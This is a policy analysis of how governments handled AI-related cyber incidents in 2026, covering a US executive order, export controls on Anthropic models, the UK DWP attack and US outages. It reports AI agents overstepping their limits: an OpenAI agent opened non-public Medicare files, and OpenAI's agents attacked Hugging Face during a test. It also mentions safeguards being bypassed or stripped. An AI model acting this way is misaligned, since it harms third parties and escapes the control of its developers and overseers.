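Section 2 is about defence, and most of its deadlines were 30 days after the signing. The Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems had to prioritise defending their networks. CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. It also had to help those agencies, the states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, which could include covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.

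The White House budget office had to look for grant money for people developing ways to find flaws with AI, and the government's personnel office had 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Under Section 4, the attorney general is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

These provisions bind federal agencies, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The order can't provide new money, because Congress controls spending. Even so, this part of the order best fits the motive of preventing harm. Helping rural hospitals would produce little intelligence and do little to protect a president from blame, but the hospitals badly need the help. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity, the protection of critical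 infrastructure and American leadership in AI as the order's aims. However, much of the work falls to CISA, which had just lost staff.

### What agencies have carried out

Gold Eagle exists, and the review was ready on time. An official confirmed on 3 August that the review was ready but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

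The White House testing framework was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but didn't say whether the review had changed anything. OpenAI also has its own safeguards for the model, so outsiders can't tell what the government added.

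Much less is publicly known about the help for hospitals and utilities. In June, officials at several civilian agencies were still complaining that they had no access to Mythos, which suggests that the order's promise of tools for small utilities would take a while to fulfil.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests, hackers could learn which skills it can measure, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But a hacker would gain nothing from knowing how many models the NSA had reviewed or how many releases had changed because of those reviews. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classification also lets the government widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

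Announcing the review but hiding its results fits the motive of limiting blame better than the other two motives. After an attack, officials could point out that they had tested the model, and nobody could check whether they had ignored a warning. But companies also like confidentiality, and they may have cooperated only on that condition. The suspicion that officials were limiting blame would be much weaker if they published yearly totals after bad years as well as good ones.

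### The restriction on foreign users

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

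Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. A US official confirmed the directive in a Reuters report, which The Express Tribune published as *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thought customers would soon have to prove their citizenship.

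On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Foreign customers got Fable 5 back the next day, with tighter safeguards.

According to Mayer Brown, the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to a model. It had controlled the export of chips, and under Biden it had briefly planned to control the files that make up a model. Letting a foreigner use American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export. The letter thus gave the government a way to take a model off the market, a power that the order signed ten days earlier had not created.

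### What the restriction did to allies

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that events in June showed how quickly Washington can withdraw it. Allied customers who lost access to the models usually had no claim under their contracts. The letter initially made no exception for allies, and officials published no criteria for it. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

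Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A European frontier model would be harder to build than Galileo, because the cost of training the best models keeps rising and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power.

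America's allies could fall back on open-weight models, but Chinese companies make the best ones, and Beijing could stop those companies from releasing future versions. An American restriction meant to keep a model from China could therefore make the allies more dependent on Chinese models.

Woodward and Rogoyski published the paper as a draft without peer review, and its account of June relies heavily on law firms and commentators. They admit that the danger to allies is mostly in the future, because basic security failures still cause most intrusions. In June the loss hurt organisations that were already using the models to find flaws.

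### Why did Lutnick do it?

The stated reason was to prevent harm. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters account relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports that someone had found a way round the models' safeguards. If so, officials had a specific and urgent reason to act, which would explain clumsy steps such as cutting off British testers and Canadian banks, which did nothing to stop Russian spies.

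Gaining access is an unlikely motive, since the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos in the same month. Limiting blame is more plausible, because officials who knew about the flaw and left the model online would have had no excuse after an attack. But the decision was visible and angered allies and customers, and officials who fear blame usually try to avoid such decisions.

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic suggests punishment as another motive. Lutnick's letter went only to Anthropic, although OpenAI already had a model that Axios considered as capable as the first version of Mythos. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers had agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. If so, Lutnick may not have needed to write to them. A technical account of the flaw would help test this explanation, because punishment is a more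 likely motive if rivals' models had the same weakness and stayed online.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as a way for the companies to police themselves.

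The accord could prevent some harm. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three intrusions happened because companies failed to supervise their own tests, and a competent auditor might have noticed the problem in advance. Whether the accord works depends largely on whether auditors can see how a company runs its most dangerous tests, and on what happens when the company ignores their advice.

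As policy, though, the accord fits the motive of limiting blame better than any other step does. In a post quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump wrote that the companies had "confirmed their responsibilities to the American People". If another company's agents cause a disaster, he can say the company broke its word, and he won't have imposed any rule that could prove too weak. The accord gives the security agencies no obvious new access to models.

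### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. It is led by Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August and used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. Trump also named as leaders Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vance and Bessent, perhaps as ordinary members.

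The Force can't regulate companies. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play. Its charter, which the Wall Street Journal saw, also requires it to review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and to look for better ways to respond under existing law.

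Clayton and Michael both represent agencies that want to use frontier models, so access could become a bigger part of the Force's work. Michael had also argued against Anthropic's limits on military use. But Clayton's agency is supposed to warn the president about foreign threats, so its chief is a natural choice if officials mainly fear Chinese or Russian hackers. If the report recommends more money for utilities, that would suggest the motive is preventing harm, while a recommendation for broader rights to use companies' models would suggest access matters more.

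If the 120 days started with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, three months after the midterm elections. That timing is weak evidence that Trump was putting off difficult decisions until after the vote. 120 days isn't long for a government report, and a president who wanted to distance himself from the Force would be unlikely to write that it reports to "the President of the United States (ME!)".

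### Trump's refusal to brake

On 26 September 2026 the president said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press and CBS News. A president who cared mainly about blame for a cyberattack would have welcomed the chance to slow AI down that autumn. Several companies' agents had attacked third parties, and leading executives were themselves urging caution, so he could have taken their advice and shared the responsibility with them.

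These words would be very awkward after a devastating attack. They also fit his decision to postpone the order in May, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Public opinion gave him little reason to be so relaxed, since CBS News had found that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably fail to ensure that people used AI appropriately.

Trump seems to care more about staying ahead of China. Clayton said in October that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers. This aim explains the cut from 90 days to 30 and the lack of a veto at least as well as fear of blame does. It is also partly political, because opponents could blame a president for losing the AI race or damaging the economy, and that blame might hurt him sooner than a cyberattack, which may never happen.

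Trump and his advisers can also have different motives. The Times attributed the fear of political fallout to the White House in general. Advisers who would have to explain an attack to Congress have more reason to worry than a president whose supporters will mostly excuse him. The staff may have wanted a review partly to protect themselves, while Trump accepted one that didn't delay anything. The reports of factions and abandoned drafts fit this explanation but don't prove it.

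### Is the review too weak?

Companies can refuse the June review, testers can't stop a release, and the public doesn't learn the result. The review also concentrates on the weeks before release. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check just before release would have come too late. A company can volunteer an unfinished model under the order, but it would have to realise that the model is dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that regulation in general pays too little attention to how companies contain their models.

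The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises an arrangement in which the NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, because they already work with secrets and don't depend on AI companies for money. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that lawmakers in Congress attacked the whole strategy as "ad-hoc".

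Supporters can point out that developers already give testers models without safeguards, and that OpenAI submitted its most powerful model without any legal duty to do so. A compulsory system would probably need a new law, which could take years. This is a fair defence of the review as a first step, but it doesn't help with a company that is short of money and racing to release a model before its rivals, which is when a veto would matter most. Axios' sources also said companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures, so the voluntary system may work only while they fear a compulsory one.

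### Does it invite political control?

The opposite criticism is that officials could use the review to reward friends and hurt enemies. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said it could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The main danger is in the choice of trusted partners, for which the order gives no criteria. For example, officials could delay a model from a company they dislike by objecting to one partner after another. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* warns that companies with federal contracts may find that a voluntary review is compulsory in practice.

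However, a developer can opt out of the review, and the order bars using it to create a licensing system. The government's harshest measures against Anthropic also had nothing to do with the review. Hegseth blacklisted the company under procurement law and Lutnick used export controls, so abolishing the review would leave both powers in place. Those measures make Londoño's fear of political retaliation more credible, but their independence from the review weakens the case against this order.

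Anthropic has proposed a way to deal with both criticisms. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would benefit Anthropic by binding its competitors too and giving the company grounds to challenge another sudden order. The proposal is still better than an arrangement in which officials have no power to stop a dangerous model under the review but can shut one down overnight by letter.

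The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, a smaller change that wouldn't need Congress. A utility could then find out why it had been turned down, and a company could show that officials had treated it unfairly. Officials who worry about blame may resist because critics could measure their decisions against the published criteria.

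## Who answered for the breaches and outages of 2026?

Who had to answer for an incident depended mostly on its supposed cause, even where investigators had not yet established the cause. In Britain, MPs questioned the prime minister four days after an attack on the benefits system. In Australia, OpenAI apologised to a parliamentary inquiry for what one of its agents had done. In the United States, senior officials went before Congress over a week of outages that they say no attacker caused.

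### Britain: the attack on the benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other British department. On Thursday 26 November 2026 it noticed unusual activity on its systems and took almost all its public-facing services offline. According to LBC's *‘Serious cyber incident’ forced DWP to take down online systems*, these included the portals for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people out of work or on low pay, and Tell Us Once, a service for reporting a death to the government.

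The department switched the services off itself as a precaution, so the outage resulted from its caution as well as the attackers' skill. Pensions and benefits still went out. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack on Work and Pensions* reports about 2.5 million regular payments a day, worth some £1.3 billion. If the attackers had stopped these payments for several days, the attack might have counted as devastating, because millions of people would have gone without money.

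People could not start a claim or report a change in their earnings online. Some also said that their money hadn't arrived. The Department for Work and Pensions says in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* that it has seen no sign of a link to the attack, and that a small number of payments go wrong in normal times too. Its helplines kept their usual hours and stayed closed over the weekend, but the department then brought in 600 extra staff to answer calls.

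The official explanation changed quickly. On Friday Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, called the incident serious but would not say what had caused it. On Saturday the department confirmed a deliberate attempt to get into its systems. On Monday Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of MPs that questions the prime minister. Martin reports that Burnham at first said only that the activity's speed and nature pointed to AI, but by the end of his answer said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack."

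His own office was more careful that day. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him saying only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools, while investigations continued. McFadden's wording fell between the two. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes McFadden telling the Commons that ministers "believe" AI tools enabled a deliberate and malicious attack.

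"Confirming" was too strong. Ministers have cited only the attack's speed and nature as reasons, and speed is a weak sign of AI. They have not said which tools the attackers used or, as Martin points out, which agency made the assessment. IBTimes UK warns readers not to mistake the assessment for a completed forensic finding. Burnham may well be right. The NCSC had just warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which makes AI more likely in this case but doesn't prove it. NCSC experts are also helping with the investigation and may have evidence they can't publish yet.

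It is also unclear how far the intruders got. The department described an "attempt" to gain access, but in LBC's *Government minister refuses to rule out state involvement in DWP cyberattack*, Baroness Jacqui Smith, the skills minister, says that the access hadn't "gone any further than it's already gone", which implies that the attackers had some. She would not rule out the involvement of a hostile state. Some of the affected systems held personal data. The department says it has no evidence that any customer data was lost, which is only mildly reassuring in the first week of an investigation.

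### What MPs asked and what ministers ordered

Some of the sharpest early criticism of the government came from one of its own MPs, Labour's Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. She called the disruption "a wake-up call" and said her committee had repeatedly warned about weaknesses in the government's digital infrastructure. Ten days before the attack, a House of Lords committee had found the government's resilience plans outdated and said it wanted a cabinet minister to take charge of them, according to ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*.

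The Conservative MP Andrew Snowden asked what the incident would cost the department. UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) records the reply on 3 December that the department had made no estimate. That is reasonable a week after an attack, with services still down. The question was easy for ministers, who would have found it harder to explain the state of the department's older systems. But the Conservatives governed until 2024 and would have had to share the blame for those systems.

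Burnham ordered three reviews:

- an urgent investigation into the cause of the attack
- an expert-led review, run by the DWP, of the lessons for the rest of government
- a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, which the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, will commission.

Martin finds it unclear how the first differs from what normally happens after an attack on the government. The second puts the department in charge of reviewing its own failure, so a lot depends on who the experts are. The third is the most promising, because attackers who fail at one department can try another. The reviewers can draw on the government's admission in January 2026 that its approach to its own cybersecurity had failed for years, and that it could not meet a target of protecting all its organisations from known vulnerabilities by 2030. Downing Street's announcement sets no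 deadline for any of the reviews.

Universal Credit came back online on Wednesday 2 December, six days after the shutdown. The 8.4 million people who receive it could update their records again, but new applicants still had to prove their identity by phone or at a Jobcentre. The department promised to backdate delayed claims and not to cut the benefits of anyone who missed an appointment because of the attack, but cuts it had already processed would stand. It gave no dates for restoring the other services.

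Burnham told MPs that the government had been prepared and had followed "a well-rehearsed plan". Payments continued without interruption, which supports his account. Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio also praised the decision to shut down quickly, but said such shutdowns are often a "symptom of limited containment". If an organisation can't tell how far an intruder has moved through a large network full of old systems, it has to switch off everything. Illumio sells products that limit how far intruders can move, so Dearing has an interest in this diagnosis. Still, it would explain why the department shut down nearly all its online services when someone tried to gain access.

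### Does naming AI draw attention away from old weaknesses?

Blaming a breach on AI makes it sound new and hard to prevent, rather than the result of negligence such as a missing patch. If the manager of the dental practice tells her patients that an AI stole their records, some may forget to ask why the website never checked who owned record 1042. Ministers who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to mention AI quickly and repeatedly.

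*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of an exchange at the Liaison Committee. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, asked how the government would improve the country's defences against AI-enabled attacks, and what it would do about AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. Burnham's reply was almost entirely about the second question. He read from a letter in which the heads of AISI warned that AI's abilities might outrun people's ability to control it.

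He then proposed four principles for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should be a force for good that stays out of the hands of bad actors. These may be sensible, but none would make government departments replace old servers. The last principle is the most relevant to the DWP attack, but many of the attackers the NCSC has seen use open-weight models, which governments can't recall even if they agree to.

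Burnham gave one statistic about cyberattacks, saying the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so there could have been 30 reports in November after 29 in the previous six months, or 3,000 after 2,999. Reports could also have risen without a rise in attacks, because some organisations probably looked harder for signs of AI after the NCSC's warning on 24 November.

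Commentators disagreed about Burnham's motives. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought Downing Street felt it had to show a grip on the subject. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought Burnham perhaps deserved credit for changing his mind, but that taking so long reflected poorly on him. By his own account, though, Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, so the attack gave him an occasion to push a policy he had already announced.

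The government has also paid attention to the old weaknesses. The Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier models, defending with AI and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers planned to publish a national cyber plan on 9 December, after repeated delays, and to promise a review of whether a new cybersecurity law should cover government services. That would bind them to little, because the review could conclude that the law shouldn't. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, advised people to open a second bank account in case of an attack. The advice is sensible, but it leaves people to prepare for failures that they can't prevent.

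I think Burnham's emphasis drew attention to the future of AI and away from the department's own security. The public still doesn't know how the attackers got in. AI and neglect could both have contributed, as the NCSC's warning implied. If the investigation finds a guessable password or an uninstalled patch, the attack will have worked because of the department's poor security, though AI may explain why it came in November. Ministers could settle the matter by publishing the point of entry once they have closed it.

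### Australia: an OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, told the Australian government on 10 September and apologised before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. "Non-public" could describe anything from patients' claims to an unpublished form, so it is hard to tell from that description how much harm the agent did.

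Most of the blame fell on OpenAI, partly because everyone knew the agent was its own. British MPs had no suspect to question, so they questioned ministers. Australian politicians could summon a rich foreign company that had reported its own agent and apologized, which made it an ideal target for officials who wanted to avoid blame. OpenAI still deserved much of the blame, because it was responsible for what its agent could reach and for noticing when it went too far.

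OpenAI made things worse by waiting between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A company can fairly take some time to check what happened before it alarms a government, but 40 days would be much too long for a health portal, because its operators can't close a gap they don't know about. By the time OpenAI told the government, between 72 and 101 days had passed since the agent's visit, depending on the date in June.

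OpenAI's slowness may have hurt others too. The agent opened the foreign government's Medicare files shortly before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. If the company had noticed this in June, it might have tightened its controls in time to prevent the larger attack.

The Australian government also has something to explain. If a software company's agent, rather than a thief, had opened the stranger's record at the dental practice, the company would be at fault for not restricting the agent, but the practice would still have failed to check who owned the record. Similarly, a portal that exposes non-public files to a stray agent has a flaw, a wrong setting or a badly protected login, which a criminal could also have used. If officials knew nothing until OpenAI contacted them, their monitoring had also missed the intrusion for more than two months.

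These questions matter more to patients than the apology does. OpenAI can restrain its own agents but not other intruders, so an inquiry into the company alone would leave the portal as easy to enter as it was in June.

### United States: a week of outages

The American case is odder because Congress wanted someone to answer for an attack that may never have happened. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dates the main outages to 11–17 November. A Microsoft failure affected millions of users for a day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for hours, and bank customers had trouble making transactions. Internal systems at the NSA also failed.

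Officials said they had found no evidence that the failures were connected or deliberately caused, and the White House repeated this in a statement on 18 November. Trump blamed the grounding of flights on "very, very old equipment that had a heart attack", according to Skinner. More generally, he told reporters that such things happen to the big and powerful, and that the situation was "fine".

Many people weren't satisfied, including some on his own side. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, asked for briefings for members of both chambers and said it was unclear whether "some malignant activity" was involved. The Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rick Scott also called for briefings and more openness. Karoline Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary, said "transparency is key" and admitted she had been checking her bank account with some worry. All of them were asking the government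 for information, which is a weaker demand than an independent inquiry because officials choose what a briefing contains.

The House called in senior officials within about a week of the first outage. *‘What the hell is going on?’* (Geller, 2026) covers a hearing that had taken place by 19 November. The witnesses were Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the FBI's deputy director. Republicans still controlled the House, so the president's own party had summoned his officials.

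News that Cairncross was leaving as national cyber director broke on the same day. The timing doesn't establish why he left or whether he took the blame for the outages.

Officials were probably right that there was no coordinated attack. Big computer systems fail often, and after two or three prominent failures, journalists report others they would normally ignore. Several of the outages had ordinary explanations. But a finding of "no evidence" made within days is provisional, and other news made this one harder to believe. JPMorgan Chase had a separate security incident involving customers' data, and within about ten days the press was reporting real breaches at the CIA and the Air Force. Amid the doubt, people such as the activist Laura Loomer accused foreign adversaries without evidence and told Americans to keep cash at hand. The Cato Institute cites reports that social media bots were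 spreading conspiracy theories that blamed AI.

### How hurried patching causes outages

Defenders' use of AI may have contributed to the outages. The Cato Institute argues that the bank and NSA failures came from a rapid succession of patches for serious flaws that AI had discovered. It attributes other outages that week to routine malfunctions and to updates to faulty equipment.

A patch can stop a system working even if it fixes the flaw perfectly. Suppose a bank has one program that checks passwords and another, written fifteen years ago, that sends payments. A patch changes the format of the messages that the first program passes to the second. The second program can't read the new format and rejects every message, so nobody can pay a bill. Given two weeks, the bank's engineers would find the problem by testing the patch on a copy of the system. If they expect attackers to have an exploit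 by morning, they may install the patch everywhere that night.

Even careful engineers will cause more outages if they have to install more patches. Suppose each patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage. An organisation that installs 12 patches a year has an 11% chance of at least one outage (1 − 0.99^12). If it installs 250 a year, about one every working day, the chance is 92% (1 − 0.99^250). The 1% is a made-up figure, and rushing would presumably increase it.

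There was a lot to patch that autumn. According to the Cato Institute, in October AI tools found a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and it was so serious that many sites went offline while their owners fixed it. Less than a month later, AI found a flaw in another language, Java, which most federal agencies and Fortune 500 companies use. That would have been around the time of the outages, which fits the patching theory but doesn't prove it.

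This theory suits the Cato Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of AI and argues that the public was too quick to blame a technology that may have prevented something worse. The institute also states the cause of the bank and NSA outages as fact, though it admits in the same piece that people need more information about each outage.

Others offer some support. Emerson Brooking, an expert on security policy, told Skinner that every attempt to fix a vulnerability risks knocking dependent systems offline, as Americans had seen repeatedly in those days. Skinner also reports that officials traced the grounded flights to problems during an upgrade of ageing infrastructure. This fits Trump's remark about old equipment, since old systems are more likely to fail when changed, but the upgrade may not have been a security patch. Geller also expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems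 as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

The banks and the NSA could settle the question with their own records. If a system failed minutes after engineers installed a patch and recovered when they removed it, the patch almost certainly caused the failure. Congress could request these records once the flaws were fixed without learning anything useful to a foreign spy.

It is hard to say who should answer for this kind of outage. If Congress punishes engineers whose patches fail but never those who leave a flaw open, agencies will learn to patch slowly. It would be fairer to ask whether the agency had a spare system for testing or backup, and why it still relied on such old equipment. Several administrations and Congresses share the blame for that reliance.

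In both Britain and the United States, much of the disruption that the public noticed came from defensive measures. The DWP switched off its own services, and American organisations may have broken theirs while trying to protect them.

### The reported breaches at the FBI and in Canada

Two other incidents from the same fortnight are too poorly documented to compare. The Record, the news site Martin writes for, published a story on 23 November that the FBI was "reportedly" facing a second data breach, this one involving the National Crime Information Center. Police across the United States use that database to look up wanted people and stolen property, so a serious breach could endanger investigations. But the breach is unconfirmed, and a breach alone isn't evidence that AI was involved.

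In Canada, hackers breached the government's system for export permits. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026), a digest of other outlets' stories, says in one sentence that Canada made a claim about AI similar to Burnham's. If that is accurate, two allied governments gave the same explanation for different breaches at almost the same time. They may have been facing the same wave of attacks, or officials may now be quick to blame AI. The digest gives too little detail to tell which.

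### The three cases compared

| | Britain: DWP attack | Australia: Medicare portal | United States: outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Attackers tried to get in, and the department took nearly all its online services down | An OpenAI agent opened non-public files | Systems failed at Microsoft, the FAA, banks and the NSA |
| Stated cause | A deliberate attack, enabled by AI tools | OpenAI's own agent | No evidence of an attack; old equipment and updates |
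| Who demanded answers | MPs from both main parties | A parliamentary inquiry | Members of Congress from both parties |
| Who had to explain | The prime minister and other ministers | OpenAI | The White House and senior security officials |
| Time until they faced legislators | 4 days | 3 to 4 months after the event, 26 days after the government knew | About a week |
| What followed | Three reviews, and services returning in stages from 2 December | An apology | A House hearing and requests for briefings |
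| Main gap in the public account | How the attackers got in, and who they were | Why the portal let the agent in | What caused each outage |

Officials answered fastest when the public had noticed the problem. British and American officials had to say something at once because claimants couldn't log in and passengers couldn't fly. In Australia no service stopped, and months went by without an answer. Visible disruption is a poor guide to how serious a breach is. A spy who quietly copies health records may do far more harm than a failed update, but nobody will demand an explanation until someone discovers the theft.

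Burnham and Trump also each gave an explanation that suited the policy they already favoured. Burnham's explanation, an attack by AI, supports his call for international safeguards. Trump has dismissed such safeguards, and his explanation, ageing equipment, gives no reason to restrict AI companies. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, contrasts their positions and notes that the American counterpart of AISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. Both men may be right about the causes, but the fit between their explanations and their policies is a good reason to wait for the technical findings before accepting either account.

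### Did American voters punish anyone?

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The party also took six governorships from the Republicans. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were major factors in their choice of candidate.

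The vote came eight days before the first of the November outages and about three weeks before the press reported the breaches at the CIA and the Air Force, so voters can't have been punishing the president's party for those. They could have been reacting to earlier events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, the tampering with water systems or the October hacking spree, but the election result can't show whether they were. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters also had the economy and other issues to consider.

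The exit poll is more relevant but has its own problems. It groups AI with data centres, so a voter's answer may reflect concern about electricity bills or noise from a data centre next door. Lau and colleagues report that many candidates promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance, neither of which has much to do with cyberattacks. People also aren't very good at explaining their own votes. Nor does the answer show which way a voter leaned, since someone who wants America to beat China in AI could have said that the subject weighed heavily and then voted Republican.

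The summer's water attacks would allow a better test. Hackers changed the water pressure in only some towns, so researchers could compare how the vote shifted there and in similar towns nearby, much as Healy and Malhotra did for natural disasters. The effect might be too small to detect, because few towns were hit and the disruption was mild. But a clear drop in support for the president's party in the affected towns would be far better evidence than a national poll.

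Their victory lets the Democrats demand answers that they could previously only request. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, joked on election night that his colleagues would need to plant new forests to print all the subpoenas. They plan to ask about AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, and the White House's ties to the industry. Lau and colleagues don't list the outages as a separate topic, though "government tech", which they do list, could cover them.

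How well this works may depend on who gets the job. In October Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members have also joined a new cross-party caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The caucus can draw on its members' contacts, but only committees can issue subpoenas. If several committees divide up the subject, one could question OpenAI while another questions the banks, with neither able to see how flaws found by AI can lead to hurried patches and outages.

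## What rules decide who must answer after an attack?

Several American laws together decide who must answer for a cyberattack. Criminal law punishes the attackers if the police catch them. Most other duties fall on the organisation they broke into, because it is easy to find and had some control over its defences. Victims have weaker claims against the companies that made the software or AI model, and the government has legal immunity for many of its decisions.

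Suppose a regional chain of six hospitals uses a program that lets doctors reach patient records from home. The program's maker finds a serious flaw and releases a patch, but the chain never installs it. A year later, a criminal group downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it on the group's own machines. The model finds the unpatched program, breaks in through it and locks the records. For nine days the hospitals cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere. A woman having a stroke dies after a longer journey, and her family wants to know who will compensate them.

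### The attackers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally damage someone else's computer without authorisation. A first offence can carry ten years in prison, or life if the attackers knowingly or recklessly caused a death. Using AI is no defence, since the attackers chose the goal and set the model to work. The hospitals can also sue the attackers for their losses. Neither prosecution nor a lawsuit helps much if the attackers live in a country that won't hand them over, as with the North Korean programmer charged over WannaCry.

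The law is hard to apply when nobody ordered the attack, because it requires intent. If an AI company's agent had broken into the hospitals during a test, the company would probably not have committed this crime. Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, took a simpler view in October. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. That policy is clear enough, but a victim in court would still need a law to rely on, most likely negligence.

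### The AI developer

To win a negligence suit, the woman's family would have to show that the developer owed her reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused her death. The developer would reply that criminals had removed the safeguards and the hospitals had ignored a patch. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for a crime it should have foreseen, but no American court appears to have done so over a cyberattack carried out with a company's AI model.

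The family could also argue that the model was a defective product. In *Artificial intelligence on trial*, Loughran and Jones describe the first important ruling on this argument, in a suit by Megan Garcia, who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. The developer argued that the chatbot was a service, to which product liability doesn't apply. The court let the case proceed because Garcia complained of design defects, such as the lack of age checks. The parties later settled. Garcia's son had used the chatbot himself, but the stroke patient never used the model, which a criminal had altered.

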